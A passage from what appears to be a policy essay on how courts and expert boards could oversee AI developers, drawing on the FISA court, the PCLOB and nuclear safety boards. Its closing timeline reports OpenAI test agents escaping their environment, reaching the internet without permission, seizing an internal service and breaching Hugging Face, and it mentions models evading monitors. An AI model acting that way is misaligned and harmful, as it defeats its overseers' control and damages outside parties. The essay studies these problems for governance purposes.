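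Much therefore depends on the court's legal advisers. For *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, a 2021 study in the *Yale Law Journal*, Chin interviewed six of the court's outside advocates, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. One of the judges praised the advisers as the "keepers of institutional memory", but one of the advocates described a repetitive process with the same people, the same forms and "no fresh eyes". The law now requires at least one attorney to review each application that targets an American and give the judge a written list of its weaknesses, though that attorney still works from the government's account of the facts.

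Only the government can appeal, because it is the only party. Appeals go to a three-judge court of review, which first met in 2002. According to *Procedural Protections in a Secret Court*, only four of the more than 100 declassified opinions from the two courts between 1981 and 2018 came from the court of review. No case has gone on to the Supreme Court. Since 2015, a FISA judge has also been able to refer a legal question to the court of review, but a judge who has just approved a request has little reason to seek review of that decision.

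### The outside advocates

After Edward Snowden's revelations, Congress told the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders with security clearances, called amici curiae ("friends of the court"), whom its judges could consult. A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds that this is "not appropriate". The exception proved broad. In a 2015 case, Judge Dennis Saylor conceded that the question was significant and probably new, but declined to appoint anyone because he thought the answer was obvious.

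From 2015 to 2020, the FISA court and the court of review made 19 amicus appointments, while the FISA court received about 7,300 applications. John Cline, the only original member of the amicus panel with much experience defending people in FISA cases, resigned in 2017 without having been given a case. Amy Jeffress was given one in 2015, but she could read the secret papers only in a Justice Department conference room that closed at 5 p.m. She argued that the FBI's new rules on handling data differed from rules the court had approved in 2011, though she had not been allowed to see the 2011 rules. The amici have since gained their own offices with round-the-clock access, but two of them told Chin that access to information was still what most needed reform.

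The amici also disagreed about what their job was, a question Congress had left open. Two thought they should give the judge their honest view of the law, whichever side it favored, and two others thought they should argue for the public's privacy.

The amici did not slow urgent surveillance, though intelligence officials had feared they would. Jim Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, said he had seen no harm to operations. But the amici also seem to have changed few decisions. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a study by Faiza Patel and Raya Koreh, found only one public case with an amicus in which the court imposed even a modest new safeguard. Better evidence in their favor is that the government withdrew or changed seven applications between 2017 and 2020 after learning that a judge was considering appointing an amicus. It may have dropped the planned surveillance or carried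 it out under a law that did not require the court's approval.

Congress has since required the court to appoint an amicus for its yearly review of surveillance under Section 702, unless the judge finds that an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Section 702 lets the NSA collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants. But Congress also limited amici to the issues that the judge identifies, whereas two of Chin's interviewees had previously felt free to raise others.

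Chin wants a permanent advocate, with a staff, to oppose the government and audit applications after judges have approved them. John Bates, a former head of the FISA court, argued against the idea during the debates before 2015 because he thought an opponent would make the government less candid. Judging by the record since then, the court needed an opponent more than it needed the added candor. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists at least four technologists, mostly from cybersecurity companies, but its judges can handle most wiretap applications without them. An AI court's advocate would need engineers on staff, because few judges could assess an unreleased AI model without their help.

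### The "rubber stamp" charge

Critics often call the FISA court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly all final applications, but it changes or refuses a much larger share when drafts are counted. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress both sets of figures for 2025. Counting only final applications, judges approved all 250 requests for electronic surveillance and changed eight of them, or 3 percent. The courts' administrators count drafts, and their figures also include requests for physical searches. Of those 257 requests, judges granted 157 as submitted and changed or refused the other 39 percent, with 82 changed, 15 denied in part and three denied completely.

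In 2024, judges granted about 76 percent of applications as submitted and denied none completely, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The figures don't show how much the judges' changes to other applications mattered, because shortening an order by a month and removing half its targets would both count as changes.

In a 2014 article, the legal scholar Conor Clarke disputed the charge that the court is a rubber stamp, arguing that its approval rate is poor evidence of how strict it is because a lax court could have the same rate as a strict one. The government chooses which applications to file, knows the standard well and has no reason to file requests it expects to lose. Judges also approve nearly all applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps, where they likewise hear from only one side.

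Clarke is right, but his argument doesn't show that the court is strict either. An approval rate also cannot show whether the facts in an application were true. Judges approved all four applications to spy on Carter Page, and each counted as a success for the government until an inspector general found errors in them.

### Facts that nobody contests

In May 2011, the government told the FISA court that one of the NSA's programs was copying some internet messages in bundles. Each year the bundles included tens of thousands of messages that Americans had sent one another inside the country. In October, Judge Bates wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe". The May disclosure was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misstatement about a major program. Bates ruled that part of the program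 broke the law and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA changed its rules, and he approved the new ones the following month.

The public did not see his opinion until 2013. Donohue (2021), in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, cites it among many cases involving the government's errors and false statements to the court. In a 2009 case, the NSA had sent search results to an email list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training. The judges in these cases acted firmly once they knew the facts, but in 2011 the court learned the facts from the agency that had got them wrong, about three years after the program began.

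The Carter Page case was worse because the government did not correct its errors until others investigated. Page had advised Trump's 2016 campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russia. More officials than usual checked the first application to surveil him before it reached the court. Four judges approved that application and three renewals. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported "so many basic and fundamental errors", including the omission of evidence in Page's favor. The department then conceded that at least two of the renewals had lacked probable cause.

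The inspector general then looked at 29 other applications. The FBI is supposed to keep a file of documents that support every factual claim it makes to the court. It could not find the files for four of the applications, and the other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or poorly supported claims, averaging 20 each. Of some 7,000 applications authorized between January 2015 and March 2020, 183 had files that were partly or completely missing. A claim can be true even if its supporting document is missing, and the Justice Department later said that only a few of the errors in the 29 applications were important. But no judge had noticed the state of the files, because judges do not normally see them.

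The amici disagreed about whether they could have helped. Cline thought neither they nor the judges could find false statements without investigators of their own. Three others told Chin that an experienced lawyer could still spot weak points and press the government for more information. Robert Litt, a former top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, said that a lawyer opposing the government would be of little use without the full investigative file, which the government had never shared.

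A judge would have the same difficulty with a developer's safety report. If the developer reported that a monitoring system caught 98 percent of a model's attempts to break rules, the judge could not tell whether the developer had used easy tests. Somebody other than the developer would have to rerun the tests.

### What voters and Congress learn

FISA judges cannot publish a secret opinion on their own, because the executive branch decides what to declassify. On March 17, 2026, the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. It still authorized another year of surveillance under Section 702. The government had 180 days to release the opinion or a summary and missed the deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.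 Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff complained on October 26 to the attorney general and to Jay Clayton, who also runs the president's Super Intelligence Force.

Meanwhile, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that more than 99 percent of the bureau's searches were compliant. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that such figures left out searches made with the filters because nobody had recorded them as searches. The judges had apparently found a problem, but the officials they had criticized could keep it from the public. Judges on an AI court should be able to publish a summary themselves unless the government persuades a higher court to stop them.

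Since early 2025, some members of Congress have been able to watch the FISA court's proceedings. The Justice Department's list of permitted observers had about two dozen names, including the Gang of Eight, the leaders of the two judiciary committees and staff they chose, according to The Record's *Congressional leaders given access to surveillance court in bid for more transparency*. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, warned that observers would miss the informal bargaining that shapes an application before the hearing. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center expected few members to find the time to attend. She thought the court's new obligation to send transcripts to the relevant committees was more useful, because many more members can read them.

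### Warrants and licenses

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for a FISA-style court to oversee AI developers. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggests creating courts to interpret the rules for AI models, but these would belong to the AI companies. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, wants developers to need a license before, during and after development, but it would come from a regulator rather than a court.

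A court could rule on government requests to inspect a developer or stop some of its work, much as judges issue warrants. Or it could do a quite different job, closer to licensing, and rule on developers' requests to train a model or use it internally.

| | Warrant | License |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The government | The developer |
| If nobody applies | The work goes on | The work stays illegal |
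| What the judge decides | Whether the government has enough evidence to act | Whether the work is safe enough |
| Who can dispute the facts | The developer | Nobody, unless Congress appoints an opponent |
| Who can appeal | Either side | Only the developer, unless the opponent is a party |

The bill closest to the warrant version comes from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. As the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* described it in June, licensed private testers would monitor the most powerful models. If a tester found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block its deployment. Allowing states to apply is sensible because a president could otherwise protect a favored company by never going to court. But a ban on release would do little about a model the developer already uses internally.

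Warrants suit judges better than licenses for three reasons: judges need a legal standard, a real dispute and facts that somebody contests.

Congress wrote a legal standard for FISA judges to apply, but no equivalent exists for AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of advanced models on "unspecified criteria". The criteria companies propose are not much clearer. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law was far more specific about overriding state laws than about danger thresholds or how to measure them. A judge could decide whether a developer had filed a false report or let a model change training code without a required human check. But whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor is a policy question until Congress defines "safe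 enough".

Gaps in the law can also leave secret activity without judicial review. In 1981, the FISA court agreed with the Justice Department that it had no power to approve secret physical searches. Donohue recounts that Congress did not give it that power until the mid-1990s, and until then the executive branch claimed it could make such searches without a judge's approval. A license that covered "training" but not the weekly retraining of a model already in use would leave a similar gap.

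The warrant version handles disputes and contested facts best. Unlike a spy, who must not learn about a wiretap, a developer can usually know about an inspection, hire lawyers and answer the government's claims. Yahoo fought a similar case in the FISA court. In November 2007, it refused to hand over users' messages under a law that preceded Section 702. It lost in 2008, and the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied and then lost its appeal. The case shows that a company can contest a secret order and that judges can enforce one.

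If the court issued licenses, the developer would be in the FBI's position in the Page case, that of an applicant who knows the facts and wants approval. Time would also be short. The FISA court's advisers get a draft seven days before a ruling, while METR's standard measurement of a single model takes at least one to two weeks. The court could instead approve a developer's rules for internal use once a year, much as the FISA court reviews the rules for Section 702. Under that program, judges review the government's procedures instead of individual orders (Baumohl 2023, *Reforming 702*). Annual approval would suit continuous work, but the judges would again rely on the developer to report its own violations.

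Fear of disaster could sway judges even if they heard from both sides. In 1979, the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Scientists gave sworn statements for both sides. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. A former FISA judge told Chin that he also hadn't wanted to "turn something down and have a catastrophe occur". In an AI case, the government could warn of disaster if the judge let a developer continue or if China got ahead, and the judge would have little basis for rejecting either claim.

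### What the Constitution lets judges decide

Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", meaning real legal disputes. Surveillance applications fit this limit awkwardly because only one side appears. Courts have accepted them largely because they resemble search warrants, which judges have always granted after hearing one side. Laurence Silberman, who sat on the court of review, still thought FISA was a mistake. He told Chin that judges are unelected and "never should be given any authority over policy questions".

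A government request to inspect or restrain a developer would be easy to fit within Article III, but a license would be harder. In 1930, the Supreme Court refused to hear a case about a General Electric radio station because Congress had let a court in Washington decide for itself who deserved a broadcasting license. The justices said that such decisions were administrative and that they could not review them. Congress responded by limiting the lower court to legal questions about the radio regulator's decisions.

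A court that licensed AI models might still survive a constitutional challenge if Congress designed it well. For much of American history, immigrants asked judges directly for citizenship, and in 1926 the Supreme Court held that these requests were real cases. The law set out what an applicant had to prove, and the government could appear and object. Congress could copy both features for AI, but it would need a precise standard and an agency capable of arguing against the developers. Such an agency could issue the licenses itself, with judges reviewing its decisions.

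Congress could avoid the Article III problem by creating a specialized court outside that article, like the Tax Court, whose judges serve 15-year terms. But the new court's judges would not have life tenure, and life tenure is the best reason for choosing judges. Either way, Congress would have to legislate first. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a strong system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation.

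### Inspecting a company

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to look around Bill Barlow's plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business, and Barlow refused. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the inspector needed a warrant, but it made warrants for such inspections easy to get. The government could get one by showing that it had chosen Barlow's business under a neutral plan for inspecting many businesses, even if it had no evidence that he had broken the law.

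This rule would suit internal deployment, because outsiders rarely have evidence of what happens inside a developer. An agency could plan to inspect every company that trains models above a certain size, visiting each one twice a year on random dates. A judge could approve each visit even if there were no sign of wrongdoing. The judge would mainly check that the agency had followed its plan, which would make it harder for officials to single out a company that the president disliked.

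The government can inspect a few closely regulated industries without a warrant, if the law sets clear limits on the inspectors. The Supreme Court has put liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and junkyards in this group. In 2015 it refused to add hotels, and AI companies would have a good argument that they don't belong either, since the government has regulated them lightly. The same decision held that a business must normally have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing to hand over records. A court with secure rooms and staff with security clearances could hear a developer's objections within days, without exposing the developer's trade secrets.

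### Acting first and asking a judge later

In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance before a FISA judge approves it, but must notify a judge at the time and file a full application within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence.

The same procedure could work for AI. An official who learned that a model was evading its monitors could order the developer to halt it that day. The government would then have a week to justify the order to a judge, with the developer present to respond. The shutdown of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 lasted 19 days. Under this rule, officials would have had to defend it before a judge by the seventh day.

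Congress would also have to specify what happens if the judge has not ruled by the seventh day. If the halt ended automatically, a developer could benefit by flooding the court with technical documents. But an automatic extension could let the government keep a company closed on weak evidence. Congress could let the judge extend the halt once, for a fixed period, after finding that the government was likely to win.

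Ordinary federal judges can already do something similar. They can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can last up to 14 days. They also routinely keep trade secrets sealed. The main advantages of a special court would be judges with experience of AI cases and a staff with security clearances and technical training. But its judges would be slow to gain that experience. The FISA court receives hundreds of applications a year, while an AI court that handled inspections and emergencies might go weeks without a case, because there are only about five leading developers.

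## An independent expert board

A board of experts could study AI developers all year, whether or not anyone had brought a case, and its members could include engineers. The closest American model is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which has published some of the clearest public accounts of secret surveillance. But the PCLOB can only give advice, and it has spent years without enough members to function. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed three of its four members. The Supreme Court has since made it much harder for Congress to protect members of any board that gives orders to companies from dismissal.

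### How the PCLOB works

The PCLOB's five members serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law requires the president to choose them only for their qualifications, including expertise in civil liberties and privacy. The chair works full-time, while the government pays the other four by the day and limits how many days they may work each year.

The board's members and staff can read federal agencies' files, including classified ones, and question agency employees, though covert operations are off limits. If an agency withholds something, the board can take the matter to the agency's head. The board has much less power outside the government, because it cannot issue a subpoena itself and has to ask the attorney general, who can refuse by explaining why in writing. An administration that wanted to shield a company could therefore keep the company's documents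 from the board.

The board cannot order anyone to do anything. It advises agencies as they draft their rules, reviews programs that are already running, and reports to the president and Congress. It must publish as much of each report as the secrecy laws allow, but the executive branch decides what to declassify, and the board does not always ask for declassification. One member criticized the board for not trying to get its report on XKeyscore, a tool the NSA uses to search internet traffic, declassified.

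### What its reports changed

The board's first major investigation followed Edward Snowden's disclosure of the NSA's phone records program in June 2013. Members of Congress asked the board to look into the program, and it reported in January 2014. Three of the five members concluded that the program was illegal and should end. The board also checked the government's claims of success against classified case files. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

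Nobody outside the government could have established that. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year, though the board was not the only influence. Advisers appointed by President Barack Obama recommended a similar change a month before the board did, and a federal appeals court ruled the program unlawful in May 2015. The board was also late, opening its inquiry only after a leak, although the NSA had been collecting the records since 2001.

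Its reports on surveillance under Section 702 had mixed results. In July 2014, the board found the core of the program lawful and valuable and recommended ten changes, including tighter rules on searching for Americans' messages. Agencies had acted on most of them by early 2016. In September 2023, three members recommended requiring FISA court approval of the FBI's searches for Americans' messages. Congress renewed the program the following April without that requirement. A House amendment to require warrants for such searches failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

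The members split three to two over the phone records and again over the 2023 recommendation, with the two Republicans dissenting both times, even though all five members had access to the same classified files. Members of an AI board could likewise agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether its developer should use it.

Seven months is quick for an inquiry as thorough as the one into phone records. But if AI time horizons double every four months, they more than triple in that time.

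The board's staff published another report on Section 702 in the spring of 2026, shortly before Congress had to vote on renewing the program. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), the staff found that the FBI's searches for Americans' messages had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. The staff also told voters about the search filters that the FISA court had reportedly objected to in March, while the court's own opinion was still secret. Both the report and the blog are broadly favorable to the program. A full board might have reached the same view, but Trump had already dismissed the members most likely to dissent.

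### Extending the board to AI

In 2024, Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* proposed that Congress either give the PCLOB authority over AI used for national security or create a similar body. Judging by the article's figures, the board would have to grow substantially. At the end of 2023, it had 25 staff, only one of them a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general had $214.9 million to oversee that one department. The PCLOB was responsible for all US counterterrorism, which cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018. It had issued eight public reports and four follow-up assessments since its creation.

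The article attributes this slow pace partly to part-time membership. Most members had stayed for about three years, and only one had served a full six years. The article proposes full-time members, some with expertise in machine learning, and salaries that could attract engineers. A senior official at each agency would have to tell the board about every national security AI system in use or under consideration. The board could examine a system's training data and tests, and recommend that the agency stop using it.

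All of this concerns systems that the government uses. Developers come into the proposal mainly as outside companies that might hold relevant documents. To oversee their internal work, Congress would have to go further:

- The board's mandate would have to cover private research, and dangers such as a model that evades its monitors, as well as privacy and civil liberties.
- The board would need its own right to enter a developer's offices and use its models, with a judge's approval where the Constitution requires it.
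- Somebody would need the power to act on its advice. An agency that ignores the PCLOB still answers to the president and needs money from Congress, but a developer could ignore a similar board at little cost.
- The board would have to protect trade secrets as well as classified information, and keep each developer's secrets from its competitors.
- Members could not do outside work for the industry, which would be a temptation in a part-time job.

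### Empty seats

The PCLOB legally became an independent agency in January 2008, but Obama did not nominate a full set of members until December 2011, almost three years into his presidency, and the Senate did not confirm any until August 2012. The board needs three members for a quorum, which it lacked again from early 2017 to October 2018 and for several months before February 2022. In all, it could not function fully for roughly 7 of its first 17 years. This happened without any president dismissing a member, because a board also stops working when a president is slow to nominate members or the Senate is slow to confirm them.

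On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). They refused, and the White House dismissed them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that it also dismissed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join the lawsuit the other two filed. Felten, a Princeton professor, was the board's only computer scientist. The dismissals left the board with one member, a Republican.

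In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruled that LeBlanc and Felten were still members. LeBlanc's term ran until January 2028. Felten's had expired, but the law let him stay until January 2026 unless the Senate confirmed a successor sooner. An appeals court suspended the ruling that July and was still considering the case in November 2026. By then Felten's time had run out and LeBlanc had lost almost two years of his term. A dismissed expert can therefore win in court and still be kept off the board until their time runs out.

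### What protection Congress can still give

In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three judges of the D.C. Circuit explained that they had suspended the reinstatement because they thought the government would probably win. The PCLOB's members report only to the president, and the law that set up the board does not limit his power to dismiss them. Courts have occasionally assumed such a limit when Congress left it out, but only for bodies that decide cases, whereas the PCLOB only analyzes and advises.

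That was a prediction, not a final judgment. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that when an appeals panel heard the case in November 2026, a lawyer for the dismissed members pointed to changes Congress had made to the original law. The 2007 law moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President and removed the 2004 law's clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure.

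Congress could avoid this dispute for a new board by writing into the law that the president may dismiss members only for stated causes. But the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) severely limits where such a rule can apply. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed this only for causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, the justices ruled six to three that the law was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of such commissions.

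According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court majority held that because the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, the president must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The justices did not fully define executive power, but they wrote, "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." Their examples were issuing rules that bind private parties, deciding cases against them and suing in federal court.

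A board that could order a developer to halt a model would fit this description, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. Lower courts had already applied similar reasoning to the National Labor Relations Board, from which Trump removed Gwynne Wilcox with more than three years left in her term. Proskauer's *End Of The Line* (2026) reports that in October the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal. The justices upheld protection from at-will dismissal for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack.

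Members of an advisory board might still be protected from dismissal by the president. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". In 1976, the Court accepted that a commission whose members Congress appointed could investigate and gather information, because congressional committees do the same. The president also cannot dismiss the head of Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. An AI board on this model could inspect developers and publish its findings without fear of dismissal by the president. However, it could not order a developer to stop, and it would depend on Congress for funding.

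Congress may also be able to protect a board's senior staff. In November 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld a law under which the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, can lose his job only if an advisory board approves. According to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026), the judges reasoned that the president kept enough control because he could dismiss the board's members. Trump had already dismissed six of the seven without replacing them, so he could not get the board's approval.

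The chief engineer of an AI board could have the same protection. A president could still force the engineer out, but might first have to replace several board members and get the Senate to confirm their replacements, in public. The Supreme Court may reject this arrangement, because in *Slaughter* it did not decide how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials.

### Inspectors at nuclear weapons sites

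The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer technical precedent than the PCLOB. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose members. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.

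The board has more than 100 staff and keeps resident inspectors at sites such as Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. The inspectors watch the work, attend meetings and look into mishaps, and the board regularly publishes their short reports. Since the board can publish reports from inside a weapons plant, an inspector at an AI developer should be able to publish something useful too.

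Private contractors run these sites, so the board has experience inspecting companies. But its recommendations go to the energy secretary, who must respond and may reject them. If the secretary accepts one, he or she can require the contractor to comply. No official has similar authority over an AI developer's internal work, so a board that copied this model would have nobody to send its recommendations to.

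Even the board's right to enter the sites has been challenged. In 2018, the Energy Department issued an order limiting which facilities and documents the board could see. Congress responded in December 2019 by guaranteeing it "prompt and unfettered" access. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the board's own chairman, Sean Sullivan, had privately suggested in 2017 that the Trump administration abolish it. The board was not abolished, but departures in 2025 left it without the three members it needs for a quorum. Its inspectors could keep working because they do not need a vote before each visit. An AI board's staff should also be free to inspect and publish when seats are empty.

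### A board that could refuse permission

Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken over AGI development and runs it as a single project. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. The board could block the project from training a large model at a new level of computing power or from using an internal model for particular kinds of research.

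The project's engineers would need the board's permission at four possible points:

1. before a model's main training
2. after that training, when they want to refine the model for particular purposes
3. before anyone uses the model inside the project
4. before they give it access to more systems, data or computing power

Each time, they would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test.

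A board that votes on safety cases is too slow for an emergency, so the plan would let any member of a technical team halt a training run at once. That person might have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, it would reach the board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. This sensibly combines speed with deliberation, provided that the person who stops the work does not suffer for it.

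The board would judge only whether the work was technically safe. Political leaders would decide how to use the AI or negotiate with rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the technical and political judgments overlap, since fear of falling behind could affect how much risk the members accept. She also doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for a much more advanced model, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Board members would be under great pressure to let it continue.

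She was writing nine months before *Slaughter*. The president can now probably dismiss members who refuse permission, but her supermajority rule would make that less useful. On a five-member board, the rule would probably require four votes. A president who dismissed two opponents would be left with three members, too few to approve anything until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Empty seats prevent the PCLOB from reporting, but under this rule they would delay the AI project itself, so a president in a hurry would need to fill them.

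Applying the plan to private developers would take many more people, because the board would have to follow about five companies instead of one project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the closest example of a board with binding power. The commission has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 employees to oversee 54 nuclear power plants.

### Evaluators and auditors from the private sector

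Developers have offered to admit private experts without waiting for Congress. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn of a problem on the day it happens. METR, by contrast, studied the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents after it was over. But an embedded evaluator can report a problem outside the company only if the company agrees. No law requires either company to keep its promise or stops it from removing an evaluator. Congress could make the arrangement much stronger by requiring evaluators to report serious problems to a public body and the company at the same time.

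Evaluators who spend every day with a developer's staff may also come to see things as the staff do. Regulators call this capture, meaning an overseer starts to serve the interests of those it oversees. Bank regulators have seen it among the examiners they place in large banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York quoted one employee, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Embedded evaluators need managers who work elsewhere, read their work critically and reassign them regularly.

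Auditors visit a company rather than working there permanently, which makes it easier for them to stay independent. Both the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's proposal for a federal law would give outside auditors a role. But the Institute for Security and Technology noted that OpenAI's proposal is vague about danger thresholds. Without a threshold, an auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures but not whether a model is too dangerous to use.

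The institute's other worry, that private assessors would depend on a few customers, has a precedent. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its books and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required a new partner to take charge of each company's audit every five years.

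AI auditors would need similar rules, with a much shorter rotation. It would also help if developers paid into a common fund and a public body chose each company's auditor. An auditor could then report problems without losing the customer, though it would have an incentive to please the public body.

### Unelected experts with industry ties

Nobody elects a board of experts, yet its members would make political choices about how much risk the public should bear. Roberts answered in *Slaughter* that officials are accountable if the president can dismiss them, because voters can replace the president. That accountability is weak when the work is secret, because voters cannot judge whether a board member deserved dismissal.

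Congress could require the president to give it written reasons for dismissing any board member. It could also require the board to publish each member's vote and a short version of any dissent, with the secrets removed. Neither rule would prevent a dismissal, so both would have a better chance in court than a ban on dismissals. Voters would at least learn from the published votes when the experts disagreed.

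The experts' ties to industry are a more practical difficulty, and even independent groups have such ties. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models.

Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit members from the government's testing center, CAISI, and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She warns that a distinguished career in AI is not enough, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Those who knew the ideas tended to see more danger, so choosing members for this knowledge would tend to select people who were already worried. They might be right, but developers would call the board biased. Including a few members from outside that group would make the board's findings more persuasive.

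Several safeguards could reduce the conflicts of interest, each at some cost:

- Members could have to sell their shares in AI companies before they start. Federal tax law already lets officials who must sell investments postpone the tax on their gains, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly.
- Former employees could stay out of decisions about their old company for two years. On a five-member board, each absence would remove a fifth of the votes.
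- Members could agree not to work for a developer for some time after they leave. This would deter young engineers more than people near retirement, who may have less recent experience with the models.
- Congress could reserve some seats for people who have tested weapons or run nuclear plants. They would know less about AI, but they would have practice in spotting a weak safety argument.

Rules about inspectors' financial interests cannot do much about their friendships. AI safety is a small field, and inspectors may have studied or worked with the people they inspect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years at one plant. An AI board would need to move inspectors between developers much sooner, perhaps every year, and with each move it would lose some of what they had learned about the company.

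## Three cases put to each overseer

A committee, agency, court or board can handle one kind of problem well and another badly. Three episodes from 2026 show this: a hacking emergency, a quiet decision inside a company, and a dispute between a company and the Pentagon. We can only guess how an overseer with secret access would have behaved in each, but what happened limits the guesses.

### The breach of Hugging Face

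In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to CyberScoop, the model mainly responsible was used only by a small number of OpenAI staff for internal research. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. Day 0 is July 11, when the attack began.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | -46 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
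| June 27 | -14 | An alert leads staff to the message board, and they advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | -6 | A second alert shows that agents have taken over an internal software service, which OpenAI shuts down |
| July 7 | -4 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11 to 13 | 0 to 2 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | 5 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was responsible |
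| July 20 | 9 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | 10 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 25 | 14 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| July 29 | 18 | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research arrive at OpenAI |
| August 10 | 30 | A California official says the breach did not have to be reported to the state |
| August 26 | 46 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |
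| September 9 | 60 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry |
| September 30 | 81 | Hawley holds a hearing, and a federal official confirms an investigation of AI developers |
| October 1 | 82 | California's attorney general announces a subpoena to OpenAI |
| November 16 | 128 | California sues OpenAI |

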